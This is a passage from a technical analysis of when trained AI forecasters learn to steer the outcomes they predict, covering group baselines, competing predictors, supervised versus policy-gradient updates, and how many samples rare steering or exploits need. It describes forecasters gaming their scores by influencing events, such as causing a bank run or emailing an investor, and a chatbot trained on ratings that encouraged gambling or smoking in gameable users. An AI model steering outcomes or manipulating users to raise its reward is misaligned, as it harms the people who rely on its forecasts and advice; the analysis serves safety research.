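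Moving towards a fixed point makes a forecast honest, but it can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The prediction has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under training with a shared outcome, a model that started just below 60% would drift down to 10%, and one that started just above 60% would drift up to 90%. Worse, a model that maximised its own score would state 100%, which would produce a run with a probability of about 95%.

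### Where the cancellation fails

The −Y term cancels only if the baseline contains the same outcome as the reward. If each rollout has its own outcome, as when a simulator runs a separate audience for each, the term no longer cancels and training again pushes the predictor toward steering. The same happens if the baseline is an average over other questions or comes from a learned critic, a second model that estimates the expected reward in advance.

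Turtel and colleagues used both kinds of baseline. The most accurate of their models trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions used a learned baseline and had a Brier score of 0.199. Their questions were already resolved, so the choice of baseline could not affect steering. A developer who used the same method for retraining during deployment would keep the full push toward steering.

Ordinary calibration tests do not reveal this difference. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained simple forecasters on 10,000 synthetic questions with known probabilities. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.005 with a learned critic and 0.002 with a group average. Calibration was excellent with both methods, but the forecasts could not affect the outcomes, so the test could not show which method would reward influence.

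When Bereket and Leskovec also divided each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, the gap rose to 0.239 and the model moved to the lowest or highest forecast available. A language model trained to predict the results of gene experiments became overconfident in the same way, and the same division made forecasts too extreme in Ye and colleagues' work. A developer who finds extreme forecasts should therefore check for this division first, because a smooth lever in 1% of episodes would shift a forecast of 0.8 by only 0.0003 if the model couldn't recognise those episodes.

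When the distribution of forecasts is skewed, the cancellation is only approximate, and the term that favours forecasts near the mean also shifts the mean. Most of that shift would occur without any lever. With four rollouts and a slope of 0.1, the lever changes the term by 5%. The shift also shrinks as the forecasts converge.

The straight-line formula does not cover levers that settle the event outright, but a shared outcome weakens these levers too. Suppose one of four rollouts forecasts 1.0 and the others forecast 0.8, the developer publishes one at random, and publishing 1.0 guarantees that the round closes. If the developer publishes the 1.0 forecast, that rollout beats the group average by 0.03, compared with the 0.16 it would gain over an honest forecast in a separate episode. If the developer publishes one of the others, the 1.0 rollout falls short of the group average by 0.03 on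 average. The second case is three times as likely, so training discourages forecasting 1.0. Training starts to favour 1.0 only once the model forecasts it in more than half of its rollouts.

This protection depends on the rollout having no information about whether the developer will publish it. A rollout that could settle the event another way, such as by emailing an investor, could state 1.0 whenever it did so. If the three other rollouts stated 0.8, its score would beat the group average by 0.03 every time. Group baselines therefore give much weaker protection when a model can act on the world during training.

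### Scoring predictors against one another

Hudson proposes a scoring rule with the same algebra as a group baseline. Several predictors forecast the same event, and each is rewarded with its own score minus the average score of the others. With two predictors, the rewards sum to zero. If both state 0.8, making the round more likely to close raises both scores equally, so neither predictor's reward changes.

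In Hudson's main setting, a decision-maker asks the predictors what would happen under each possible action, then picks the action with the best predicted outcome. A lone predictor could misdescribe the best action to get the decision-maker to choose one with a more predictable result. Hudson proves that competing predictors have no such incentive if the decision-maker combines their answers in a suitable way, and that no other form of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by default. For single forecasts, however, similar incentives may arise by accident, because developers often choose group baselines to avoid training a critic.

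Hudson tested the rule in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, letting the training gradient pass through the effect of predictions on the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the chosen action because they steered the choice towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, the models had already learned to manipulate the decision before the test began. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more fully than training with the path of influence cut off.

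The proofs assume that all predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor has better evidence and honestly states 0.8, while its rival states 0.7. If the first predictor raises the chance of a closed round by one percentage point, it gains 0.002 relative to its rival. Without a rival, it would gain 0.006, so competition removes two-thirds of the incentive in this case. The second experiment is mildly reassuring because manipulation still declined when the two predictions differed, but the differences were small.

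### Why supervised gradients give no reward for steering

Supervised learning avoids the push toward steering without having to compare forecasts. The training program treats the recorded outcome as a constant, calculates how a slightly different forecast would change the Brier score, and adjusts the model accordingly. Deliberately blocking part of such a calculation is called a stop-gradient. None is needed here because the outcome is already plain data.

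Suppose the model states 0.8. If the round closes, the update pushes the forecast up with a strength of 0.4, and if it fails, down with a strength of 1.6. With an 80% chance of success, these balance. At the best steering forecast, 0.8375, the chance is 0.80375 and the average push is −0.0675, back towards 0.8. A policy-gradient learner with a critic gets the same push, but it learns from the rewards that followed the forecasts it sampled, and those rewards reflect any change the forecasts made to the outcome. This adds a steering push of +0.0675 at that point, which cancels the first, so the forecast stays at 0.8375.

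The supervised update has no steering term. If the slope is below 1 and the updates are small enough, the forecast therefore settles at the fixed point whatever the lever rate, as it did under repeated retraining.

Language-model forecasters complicate this because they usually write out their reasoning before they give a probability. A developer can train the final probability with a supervised gradient, but training the sampled reasoning normally requires a policy gradient. If the policy-gradient training uses a critic, it can still reinforce reasoning that leads to forecasts that steer the outcome.

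## How many rewarded samples a policy-gradient learner needs

A learner may never learn to steer even when steering raises the expected reward, because it is trained only on the rewards of the forecasts it sampled. The update it computes from a batch of episodes combines signal, which is the average update over infinitely many episodes, with noise, which comes from chance in which forecasts the model sampled and how the events turned out.

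*Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a parameter's update as the size of the update's mean divided by its standard deviation. *SPEED-RL* (2025) uses a squared version and shows that when this is near zero, a single update is expected to improve the policy negligibly. Averaging over n independent episodes leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n, so a weak signal can still exceed the noise over a long run.

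### The bound for rare rewards

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that when the reward is zero except on an event of probability ε, a gradient estimate from one sample has a signal-to-noise ratio of at most √ε. Finding even the sign of the gradient therefore takes at least about 1/ε samples.

The proof compares the mean contribution to the update with the root-mean-square contribution, which Song and colleagues use as the noise. The mean is ε times its value when the event occurs, and the root mean square is √ε times its value when the event occurs. A mean can't exceed a root mean square, so the ratio of the two is at most ε/√ε = √ε. The lemma covers a learner without a baseline, but *The Variance of Thought* (2026) also gets a ratio of about √ε for a choice between two actions with a baseline.

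In the earlier illustration, an episode has a two-in-a-million chance of yielding a rewarded steering sample. If nothing else earned a reward, a signal of one standard error would take at least 500,000 episodes, or one expected rewarded sample. Two standard errors would take four times as many episodes, or four expected rewarded samples. If steering were rarer, the learner would need more episodes to reach two standard errors, but the expected number of rewarded samples would still be four.

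### Every forecast earns some reward

Forecasting is harder than the lemma's setting because every episode gives a nonzero reward. An honest forecast of 0.8 that the start-up's round will close gets a reward of −0.04 if it closes and −0.64 if it fails. With an 80% chance of closing, that reward has a standard deviation of 0.24, whether or not anyone reads the forecast.

Suppose the model's forecasts scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the influence slope is 0.1, and the learner subtracts a constant baseline. Each forecast moves its own outcome. (With a group baseline and a shared outcome, the steering push cancels and there is no signal to find.) The steering push is then 0.06, so a forecast 0.1 above the average gains 0.006 from steering, against noise of 0.24. Over n episodes, the estimated slope of reward against forecast has a standard error of

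0.24 / (0.1 × √n) = 2.4/√n.

For 0.06 to equal two standard errors, √n must be 80, so the learner needs 6,400 episodes with a lever. A theorem in *RAGEN-2* (2026) caps the ratio for G samples at √G times the spread in reward divided by the reward noise. With a spread of 0.006 and noise of 0.24, the cap reaches 2 at the same 6,400. Bolder forecasts have noisier rewards, which raises the figure by about a third.

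About 26 of those 6,400 episodes are rewarded steering samples, because half the forecasts lie above 0.8, by 0.08 on average, and an overshoot of 0.08 changes the outcome 0.8% of the time. The learner therefore needs about 26 rewarded samples, compared with four in the lemma's setting. The other inputs are assumptions, and doubling the spread would cut the 6,400 episodes to 1,600.

The accuracy gradient also competes with steering. If a model states 0.77 for an event with a 0.8 chance, its accuracy gradient is 0.06, as large as the steering gradient. While the model is off by several percentage points, it mostly learns calibration. Once it is accurate, the accuracy gradient fades but the outcome noise remains. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found the same pattern in control problems, where noise typically grew relative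 to signal as the policy approached an optimum.

### How the number grows as levers become rarer

If the model can recognise levers, it can learn to behave differently in episodes that have them, and the other episodes only delay this learning. If 1% of episodes have levers, collecting 6,400 episodes with levers takes 640,000 episodes in total.

If the model can't recognise them, dilution cuts the average steering push from 0.06 to 0.0006. A signal 100 times weaker takes 10,000 times as many episodes to detect, or 64 million. These contain 640,000 episodes with a lever and about 2,600 rewarded steering samples. In general,

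n = 4 × [reward noise / (forecast spread × steering push)]²

total episodes = n/f if the model recognises levers

total episodes = n/f² if it does not.

Halving the lever rate therefore doubles the required run for a model that recognises levers and quadruples it for one that doesn't.

| Lever, for an event with p = 0.8 | Total episodes at f = 1% | Total episodes at f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, model recognises levers | 640,000 | 6.4 million |
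| β = 0.1, model cannot recognise levers | 64 million | 6.4 billion |
| Stating 1.0 settles the event, model recognises levers and states 1.0 in 1% of those episodes | 90,000 | 900,000 |

The last row is much lower because the gain is large. Stating 1.0 earns 0.16 more than an honest forecast, and the average reward of nine honest forecasts has a standard error of 0.08, so nine attempts are enough for the gain to equal two standard errors. All nine earn the maximum reward, although about seven of the rounds would have closed anyway. At one attempt per 100 episodes with a lever, nine attempts take 900 such episodes.

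In that row, the learner must recognize which episodes have a lever. Stating 1.0 for every start-up loses 0.04 in each episode without a lever, so it produces a net gain only if more than 20% of episodes have one.

These totals are large compared with published training sets. *FutureWorld* gave each model about 2,600 resolved questions in eight days, and the largest set used by Turtel and colleagues had 110,000. The questions in that larger set were already resolved, so it only illustrates size. Questions are a better measure than rollouts because rollouts on the same question share its outcome noise.

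At a lever rate of 1% and a slope of 0.1, 110,000 questions would give a model that recognises levers a signal of 0.83 standard errors, so its estimated gradient would point towards steering about 80% of the time. For a model that can't recognise levers, it would do so 53% of the time, which is close to chance. With 2,600 questions, even a model that recognises levers would reach only 55%. Where a forecast settles the event, 110,000 questions would supply about 11 attempts, which is enough to learn from, but 2,600 would probably supply none.

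Deployment retraining can pass the threshold much sooner. In the earlier high case, with a lever rate of 70% and a slope of 0.5, the steering push is 0.3, and about 520 forecasts are enough even if the model can't tell which ones people will act on. In the middle case, with a lever rate of 10% and a slope of 0.1, a model that recognises levers needs 64,000 forecasts and one that doesn't needs 640,000. The earlier estimate assumed 100,000 forecasts, so the model would pass the threshold only if it could recognise levers.

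### How long a rare behaviour takes to grow

Steering also has to go from rare to common. Let s be the probability of steering in episodes where the model detects a lever, and suppose for simplicity that steering gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0. A learner adjusts the log-odds, z = log(s/(1 − s)), and a small change in z changes s by s(1 − s) times as much.

With a plain policy gradient, the average update to z is proportional to s(1 − s). When s is small, it therefore grows roughly in proportion to s². One factor of s appears because the model rarely tries the behaviour, and the other because a given change in log-odds changes a small probability very little. At that rate, the time needed to grow from a starting value of s is proportional to 1/s.

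Other algorithms scale the push differently. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods maximize different functions of the success probability s. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, maximizes s itself. GRPO, which divides rewards by their spread within a group, maximizes roughly the arcsine of √s. Rejection sampling, which trains only on successes, maximizes roughly the logarithm of s. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) finds the same contrast in update size, which scales with s(1 − s) when rewards aren't divided by their spread and with √(s(1 − s)) under GRPO.

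Solving the growth equation for each kind of push gives three laws. The last two columns use arbitrary time units, so their values are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Scaling of the updates | Average push on the log-odds | Time to become common | From 1% to 50% | From 0.01% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | s(1 − s) | proportional to 1/s | 108 | 10,017 |
| Rewards divided by their group spread | √(s(1 − s)) | proportional to 1/√s | 20 | 200 |
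| Equal step sizes | constant | proportional to log(1/s) | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The plain-gradient law has the strongest support. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* proves that, from some starting points, the time to escape a poor policy is at least a constant divided by the product of the best action's starting probability and its reward advantage. In the paper's simulations, the escape time nearly doubled each time the starting probability halved. The reward advantage matters as much as the starting probability, so steering that gains 0.0011, the best available at a slope of 0.1, would take about 140 times as long to grow as steering that gains 0.16.

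As the initial probability of steering falls, the number of rewarded samples needed rises much more slowly than the waiting time. Suppose each rewarded sample raises the log-odds of steering by about 0.1 under a plain gradient. Raising the probability from 1% to 50% then takes about 1,100 episodes with a lever and 56 rewarded samples. Starting from 0.01%, it takes about 100,000 such episodes but only 102 rewarded samples.

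#### Why the faster laws seldom apply

The 1/√s law assumes that groups are large enough to contain the behaviour. With eight rollouts and s = 1%, 92% of groups contain no examples of it. In a group with exactly one success, dividing by the standard deviation raises that success's weight from 0.875 to 2.65. The behaviour then grows about three times faster than with a plain gradient, but the time required still scales as 1/s rather than 1/√s.

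*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in groups with mixed results, GRPO's update becomes very large relative to an ideal gradient as success becomes rarer. This only seems to contradict the point above, because mixed groups become rarer at the same rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) tested the net effect in a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight. Dividing by the spread raised the share of the gradient that came from very hard and very easy prompts only from 14.3% to 17.0%. With very large groups, the share would have been 24.7%.

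Equal step sizes are similarly hard to achieve. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's update by its typical recent size. For a behaviour that appears in few batches, that typical size shrinks as √s and the average update before division shrinks as s, so the steps still shrink as √s. Methods that directly target the logarithm weight each success by 1/s, but the estimator in *RL2ML* (2026) returns zero when the sample contains no success. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that closer approximations to the logarithm need more rollouts when success is rare.

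In forecasting, if each rollout has its own outcome, outcome noise keeps the spread of rewards near 0.24 however rare steering is. Dividing by this nearly constant spread doesn't compensate for a behaviour's rarity, so the 1/s law is the most realistic assumption for steering.

A behaviour can grow even more slowly when another earns nearly as much reward. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, simulated three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. Plain policy gradient moved towards the second-best action and took over 7,000 iterations to escape it, even with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. A forecaster could be in a similar position early in training, with honest forecasts as the second-best action and steering as the slightly better one.

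As a remedy, Mei and Osband propose giving more weight to updates from surprising successes and less to those from surprising failures. In the limiting form of this method, the bound on escape time grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the dominant action's starting probability and the best action's. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the combined probability of all the non-dominant actions, so it is still very large for a model that is honest 99.99% of the time and steers otherwise.

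### What washes steering out

The simplest way for steering to disappear is for the model not to sample it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), on a task with a starting success rate of about 0.4%, roughly 90% of the groups of 32 samples contained no success. When all the rewards in a group are equal, subtracting the average leaves no update, so the rare behaviour at least keeps its probability.

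Different forecasts get different Brier scores, so a group of sampled forecasts seldom gives zero gradient, and the model keeps updating on whatever it sampled. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a correct answer that isn't sampled gets no gradient and loses probability as the sampled correct answers gain it.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often this happens when rewards are either right or wrong. Let μ be the probability of any success and τ the probability of a particular rare kind. The chance that a group of N rollouts produces an update without containing the rare kind is

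(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

With μ = 50% and τ = 1%, this probability is 49% for two rollouts, 92% for eight and 28% for 128. It is highest for medium-sized groups because small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare success. In forecasting, nearly every group produces an update, so only the first term matters, and a group of two rollouts misses the rare behaviour 98% of the time.

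Plyusov and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they trained a language model on mathematics. They measured how often at least one of 256 attempts at a problem was correct, which depends on the model still producing rare solutions. The average was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Accuracy on a single attempt rose with group size, from 36.2% to 39.2%. They then gave less weight to groups with many successes, which raised the result for groups of eight from 64.1% to 70.3%. A similar correction in a forecasting pipeline might also help preserve rare steering, though it would need adapting to rewards that aren't binary.

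An unlucky first outcome can discourage the model from repeating a steering forecast more than a lucky one encourages it. Suppose the baseline is the average honest reward, −0.16, and the model tries 0.8375, the best steering forecast at a slope of 0.1. If the round closes, the reward is 0.13 above the baseline. If the round fails, which happens about one time in five, the reward is 0.54 below it, so one failure cancels about four successes. Honest forecasts face nearly the same imbalance, but the model samples them so often that luck averages out. An early failure makes the model sample a rare forecast even less often, which delays the successes that would make it more common again.

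**Penalties for leaving the starting model** limit how far a small gain can carry. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. At the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of steering against honesty equal their starting value multiplied by

exp(gain / penalty weight).

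With an assumed KL penalty weight of 0.01, a gain of 0.0011 raises steering from 1% to about 1.1%. A gain of 0.16 multiplies the odds by almost nine million, so the penalty does little to prevent steering when forecasts determine the outcome. The penalty can even stop rare steering from disappearing early in training, by holding its probability near the starting value. In the mathematics experiments, adding a KL penalty to training with groups of eight raised success within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 72.0%, while single-attempt accuracy hardly changed.

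Even if the model samples steering often, the accuracy it loses where there is no lever works against steering. At a lever rate of 1%, a model that states 0.8375 everywhere loses about 124 times as much as it gains, so it soon stops doing this, and more data only reinforces the change.

### Rare opportunities and evolution strategies

These obstacles are partly specific to gradient-based learning. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet, André and colleagues (2021) trained simulated agents to choose a partner for a joint task. At each step, an agent met a potentially cooperative partner with probability p. Otherwise it met a partner who always refused, so it earned nothing whatever it did. The agent had to learn how much effort to offer and which partners to accept. The episode ended with the first agreement.

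They compared PPO, a policy-gradient method with a learned critic, with an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the whole policy and moves towards those that score best. Each method had 24 runs of 200,000 episodes. When every partner was potentially cooperative, all the methods had median scores between 45 and 48 out of 50. At p = 10%, the evolution strategy averaged 46.2, while PPO averaged 35.7 with a large neural network and 24.9 with a small one.

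PPO did worse even though Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the episodes to keep the expected number of cooperative partners at 100. They attribute this to the many learning steps with zero reward, which carry little information for the gradient. Each PPO update used 4,000 time steps, so at p = 10% it covered about 400 meetings with cooperative partners instead of 4,000. The evolution strategy scored each policy over a whole episode, so the zero-reward steps made little difference.

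Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish rare significant events, which occur whatever the agent does, from sparse rewards, which the agent may never find because they depend on its behaviour. Steering involves both problems, because the lever rate f sets how often an opportunity arises and s sets how often the model tries to use it. An evolution strategy would lose much of its advantage in forecasting, because a fixed set of questions contains fewer levers when f falls, but each policy's score would still include noise from every question's outcome.

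## How many samples a value-based learner needs

A value-based learner switches to whichever forecast has the highest estimated reward, so steering doesn't have to grow slowly from rare to common. But the learner is subject to the same outcome noise.

Most forecasting questions are contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision and one reward per episode. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) treats the training of reasoning models as a contextual bandit too. The learner estimates a function Q(x, a), the expected reward for giving answer a to question x.

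Value-based methods play a minor role in training language models because no network can evaluate every possible output, according to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025). This matters less if the learner only chooses the final probability, since there are just 101 whole percentages. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that recent value-based methods for language models have needed fewer samples and trained more stably, but require more design work.

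### When the steering forecast overtakes the honest one

After each reward r, the learner updates its estimate for the forecast it gave:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q),

where α is the step size. For an ordinary start-up with a 0.8 chance of closing its round, stating 1.0 earns −0.20 on average and stating 0.8 earns −0.16. Suppose the learner then meets a recognisable new kind of question, on which stating 1.0 guarantees that the round closes. It begins with its old estimates, and every attempt at 1.0 earns 0, the maximum. With α = 0.1, the estimates change as follows:

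| Attempts at 1.0 | Estimate for 1.0 | Estimate for 0.8 | Preferred forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.200 | −0.160 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.180 | −0.160 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.162 | −0.160 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.146 | −0.160 | 1.0 |

On average, 2.4 of those three rounds would have closed anyway, so the learner may switch to steering before its forecasts have changed any outcome. It could also switch by luck where its forecasts can't affect outcomes, since three ordinary rounds in a row close 51% of the time. With α = 0.01, the switch takes 23 attempts, and 23 ordinary rounds in a row close only 0.6% of the time.

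After switching, the learner states 1.0 on every question of this kind. If there is a lever, no round fails and the learner keeps steering. If there is no lever, one round in five fails, and the first failure lowers the estimate by about 0.085, enough for the learner to return to stating 0.8. Underestimates last longer than overestimates, because a learner that has wrongly rejected a forecast tries it again only when it explores.

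Weak influence is much harder to detect. With an influence slope of 0.1, the best steering forecast, 0.8375, gains an average of 0.0011 over the honest one, but its reward has a standard deviation of 0.27. With α = 0.1, the learner's estimate of that reward would keep fluctuating by about 0.06. Even if the learner averaged all the rewards from this forecast, it would need to try it about 227,000 times for the gain to equal two standard errors.

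Fitting one smooth curve to the rewards for all forecasts takes far fewer samples, because forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 also help show which way the curve slopes at 0.8. If forecasts scatter around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner needs 6,400 episodes with a lever, the same number as a policy-gradient learner. If it can't recognise levers, the total number of episodes again grows with 1/f².

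The two learners differ more when several rollouts share an outcome, because a group baseline removes the gain from making the event more certain, while a value-based learner that fits the raw reward keeps it.

### Lucky forecasts

The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves a lower bound on this overestimate. If m actions are equally good, and their estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

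Suppose the learner has 100 samples for each of ten forecasts near 0.8. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.024, and the largest of ten such errors averages 0.037. That is about 33 times the gain from the best steering forecast, so the learner's choice among the ten is mostly luck.

Under the Brier score, more confident forecasts earn more variable rewards, so they are more likely to look best by luck. The reward for a forecast of x differs by |2x − 1| between the two outcomes. For an event with a 0.8 chance, the reward's standard deviation is therefore 0.08 for a forecast of 0.6, 0.24 for 0.8 and 0.4 for 1.0. After ten samples of each forecast, 1.0 has about a 40% chance of a better average than 0.8, although it is the worse forecast. After 1,000 samples of each, the chance is below 1%. A learner with little data will therefore often publish overconfident forecasts, and some of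 these will be steering attempts if readers can act on them.

Double Q-learning uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that this reduced overestimation in Atari games and led to much higher scores on several of them. Those games last many steps, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) traces the bias to updates that include the learner's own estimates of later rewards. A one-step forecast has no later rewards, so an overestimate can't spread this way. A second set of estimates would give a less biased value for the chosen forecast, but the learner would still choose the forecast whose estimate in the first set was high by luck.

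### Replay and rare rewards

In experience replay, a learner stores its forecasts and rewards and trains on them repeatedly. With α = 0.1, replaying one maximum reward three times raises the estimate for 1.0 as much as three separate attempts would. But replay doesn't reduce outcome noise. The average of 100 stored rewards for 0.8375 has a standard error of 0.027, or 24 times the gain from steering, however often the learner replays them.

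Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, studied rare rewards in an artificial task called the Blind Cliffwalk. An agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of n states. A wrong action ends the episode, and only the right action in the final state earns a reward, so random choices succeed with probability 1/2ⁿ. Schaul and colleagues filled the agent's memory by running every possible sequence of actions once, so that one of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 stored steps carried a reward. They varied n from 2 to 16.

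With 16 states, only one of 131,070 steps is rewarded, so a learner that replays steps at random needs that many updates on average to draw it once. An oracle that always picked the most useful step needed exponentially fewer updates than random replay. Prioritised replay, which favours steps where the learner's estimate was furthest off, also needed far fewer.

Brittain, Bertram and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay*, later calculated the expected number of updates for prioritised replay in an idealised version with α = 1:

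1 + (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2)(1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹).

For 16 states, this is about 131,000. The same reasoning gives about 262,000 for random replay, so prioritising only halves the number. With prioritising, the learner finds the rewarded step at once but must still draw each earlier step by chance. Brittain and colleagues' own method also raises the priority of the steps that led to the reward, so the number of updates grows only in proportion to n.

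A one-step forecast has no earlier steps, so prioritised replay could find a rare success immediately, but the learner has to experience that success first. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) ran a policy-gradient learner on the Blind Cliffwalk, and the number of steps it needed also grew exponentially with n.

Rewards in the Blind Cliffwalk are deterministic, but forecasting rewards are noisy, and Schaul and colleagues warn that large errors are then a poor guide to what to replay. For an honest forecast of 0.8, the learner's reward estimate is off by 0.48 when the round fails and 0.12 when it closes. If priority is proportional to the error, failures make up half of the replayed samples, although only a fifth of rounds fail. Without a correction, the learner would settle on a forecast of 0.67. Schaul and colleagues reweight the updates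 to remove this bias.

Later results for prioritised replay are mixed. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) found that no prioritised method consistently beat random replay in its control tasks. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that favouring samples that can still reduce the learner's uncertainty worked better than earlier methods on Atari games.

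Policy-gradient learners can use replay too. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) added it to language model training in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*. Standard prioritised replay made results worse because the models changed so quickly that old priorities became misleading. When they lowered the priority of older samples, replay gave better results than training without it.

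### When logged forecasts reveal influence

A learner can discover influence from stored data only if similar cases received different forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that if the forecast is a fixed function of the logged features, no amount of data can identify its effect without further assumptions.

Suppose a predictor always forecasts a 0.8 chance that a certain kind of start-up will close its funding round, and 80% of them do. The chance might be 0.8 whatever the forecast, or the influence slope might be 0.5, so that a forecast of 0.6 would have lowered the chance to 0.7. The records fit both explanations because the predictor never gave any of these start-ups a different forecast.

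A predictor can add random noise to its forecasts, so that some cases receive 0.7 and others 0.9. The closing rates will then differ by ten percentage points if the slope is 0.5 and not at all if it is zero. Replacing the model can also provide this variation, as Zillow's algorithm changes did, as long as nothing else changed at the same time. Both methods require the developer to have recorded the forecasts that people saw.

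Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which logs can reveal influence:

- **Random forecasts.** The old model must have had some chance of giving each forecast that the new model might give for the same case.
- **A predictor more complex than the process it predicts.** Suppose the outcome depends on a feature x in a straight line, plus a multiple of the forecast, and the forecast includes an x² term. Any curve in the outcomes must then come from the forecast.
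- **Forecasts in categories.** Regression discontinuity, which the hospital and school studies used, works if outcomes otherwise vary smoothly with the features.

Without randomness, the results require the features and the forecast to contribute separately to the outcome. The argument from complexity also fails if the learner is flexible enough to reproduce the predictor's curve from the features alone, as a large neural network may be.

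To test these conditions, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues took census data on income and simulated the influence of predictions, so they knew the true effect. They trained a second model on 200,000 records to predict outcomes from the features and the first model's predictions. They then replaced the first model with one trained on shuffled labels and measured the second model's errors. When the first model was a fixed linear function, including its predictions increased the second model's errors. When the first model's predictions were rounded, contained random noise or were based on squared features, including them made the second model as accurate as one trained on data from the replacement.

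A small amount of noise was enough in these experiments, but they used a lot of data and an influence strength of 0.5. For the start-up forecasts with a slope of 0.1, cutting the standard deviation of the random variation from 0.1 to 0.01 would raise the number of logged forecasts needed from 6,400 to 640,000.

Language-model forecasts often vary from one rollout to the next, but that variation may be correlated with other causes of the outcome. A rollout that finds an encouraging news story might forecast 0.9, and the round might then close for the reasons in the story. If the log omits the story, a learner could wrongly infer that the high forecast helped the round close.

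### Forecasts nobody has tried

A fitted function can lead a learner to steer without a single rewarded steering sample. With a slope of 0.5, the expected reward for stating x in the start-up example is exactly

0.3x − 0.4.

Suppose the logged forecasts are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, so the model has never overshot. The expected reward rises from −0.22 to −0.16 over this range, and a learner that extends the line will correctly choose 1.0, which earns −0.10. About 900 logged forecasts would put the estimated influence slope two standard errors above zero.

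Without a lever, a straight line would also point to 1.0, even though the expected reward would rise from −0.20 to −0.16 and then fall beyond 0.8, where the learner has no data. A learner could avoid this mistake by estimating how the forecast affects the outcome and calculating the Brier score from that estimate, because the estimated effect would be close to zero if there were no lever.

More flexible functions can fail in other ways. In one example from van Hasselt and colleagues, a flexible polynomial fit noise-free samples exactly but had larger errors away from them, and taking the maximum selected the overestimates. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the logged ones. They recommend changing a model gradually, which would also limit how far a learner could steer based on extrapolation.

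Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020) found in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* that value-based learners trained on stored data from one-step problems generalise as well as large supervised models do, while policy-based learners don't.

The episode counts below assume that each forecast has its own outcome. The counts for a slope of 0.1 use two standard errors as the threshold.

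| At a lever rate of 1% | Policy-gradient learner | Value-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, learner recognises levers | 640,000 episodes | 640,000 with one fitted curve; 2.3 billion with separate estimates, if it tries 0.8375 in 1% of episodes with a lever |
| β = 0.1, learner cannot recognise levers | 64 million episodes | 64 million with one fitted curve |
| Stating 1.0 settles the event, learner recognises levers and tries 1.0 in 1% of those episodes | 90,000 episodes to detect the gain, then more while steering becomes common | 30,000 with α = 0.1 or 230,000 with α = 0.01, then an immediate switch |
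| Several rollouts share one outcome | A group baseline cancels the steering push | The push remains, but is weaker if the developer publishes an average |
| Forecasts never sampled | No direct feedback | Can choose them by extrapolation |

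## What experiments with rare exploits show about the number of samples needed

No published experiment appears to have trained a forecaster at a known, small lever rate. The closest evidence comes from language models that learned to use an exploit, a way to earn reward without doing the task properly. Researchers can plant an exploit, measure how often a model uses it before training, and record when it becomes dominant. An exploit can be rare because few episodes reward it, which corresponds to a low lever rate f, or because the model seldom tries it, which corresponds to a low s.

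### When few episodes reward the exploit

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users played by a second language model. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling or smoking. Most gave high ratings when the chatbot discouraged the habit, while the rest, whom the paper calls gameable, did so when it encouraged the habit. The chatbot also saw notes about each user, including character traits that hinted at whether the user was gameable.

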